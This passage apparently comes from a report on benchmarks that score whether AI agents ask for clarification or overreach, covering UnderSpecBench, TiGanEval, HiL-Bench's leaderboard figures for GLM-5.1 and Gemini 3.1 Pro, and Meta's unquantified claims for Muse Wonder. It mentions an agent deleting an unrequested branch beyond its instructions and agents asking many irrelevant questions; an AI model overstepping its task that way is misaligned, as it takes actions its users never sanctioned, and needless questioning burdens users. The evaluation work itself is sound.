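There is also a tension with UnderSpecBench, which counts doing more than the task requires as a violation. An agent that prevents double charges goes beyond its literal instruction, as does one that deletes an extra branch, but the payment records support the first action and nothing in the project supports the second. A checker can distinguish the two only if its designers decide in advance which additions the evidence justifies. In TiGanEval, language models drafted these requirements and human reviewers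 checked them, so some may still be more debatable than the scoring allows.

### Leaderboards and laboratories

At least one public leaderboard now covers asking for help. Scale Labs lists HiL-Bench among more than 20 benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. The ranking probably uses pass@3, which scores only the outcome, so asking too many questions doesn't lower an agent's score.

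Scale Labs reports that GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed about 20% of the tasks, so a ranking by pass rate puts them almost level. But GLM-5.1's Ask-F1 score was 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 43%. Only 23% of GLM-5.1's questions were relevant, which a user who had to answer them would notice.

AI companies have also begun to advertise their models' ability to ask for help when appropriate. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes the models as "asking for clarification when needed" and checking in before they do anything important. Meta gives no figures for either claim, and promises a fuller report with more safety evaluations. Muse Wonder's first place on HiL-Bench somewhat supports the first claim, but every task in that benchmark has missing information. To show that the model asks only when needed, Meta would also have to publish how often it asks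 when the instructions are complete.
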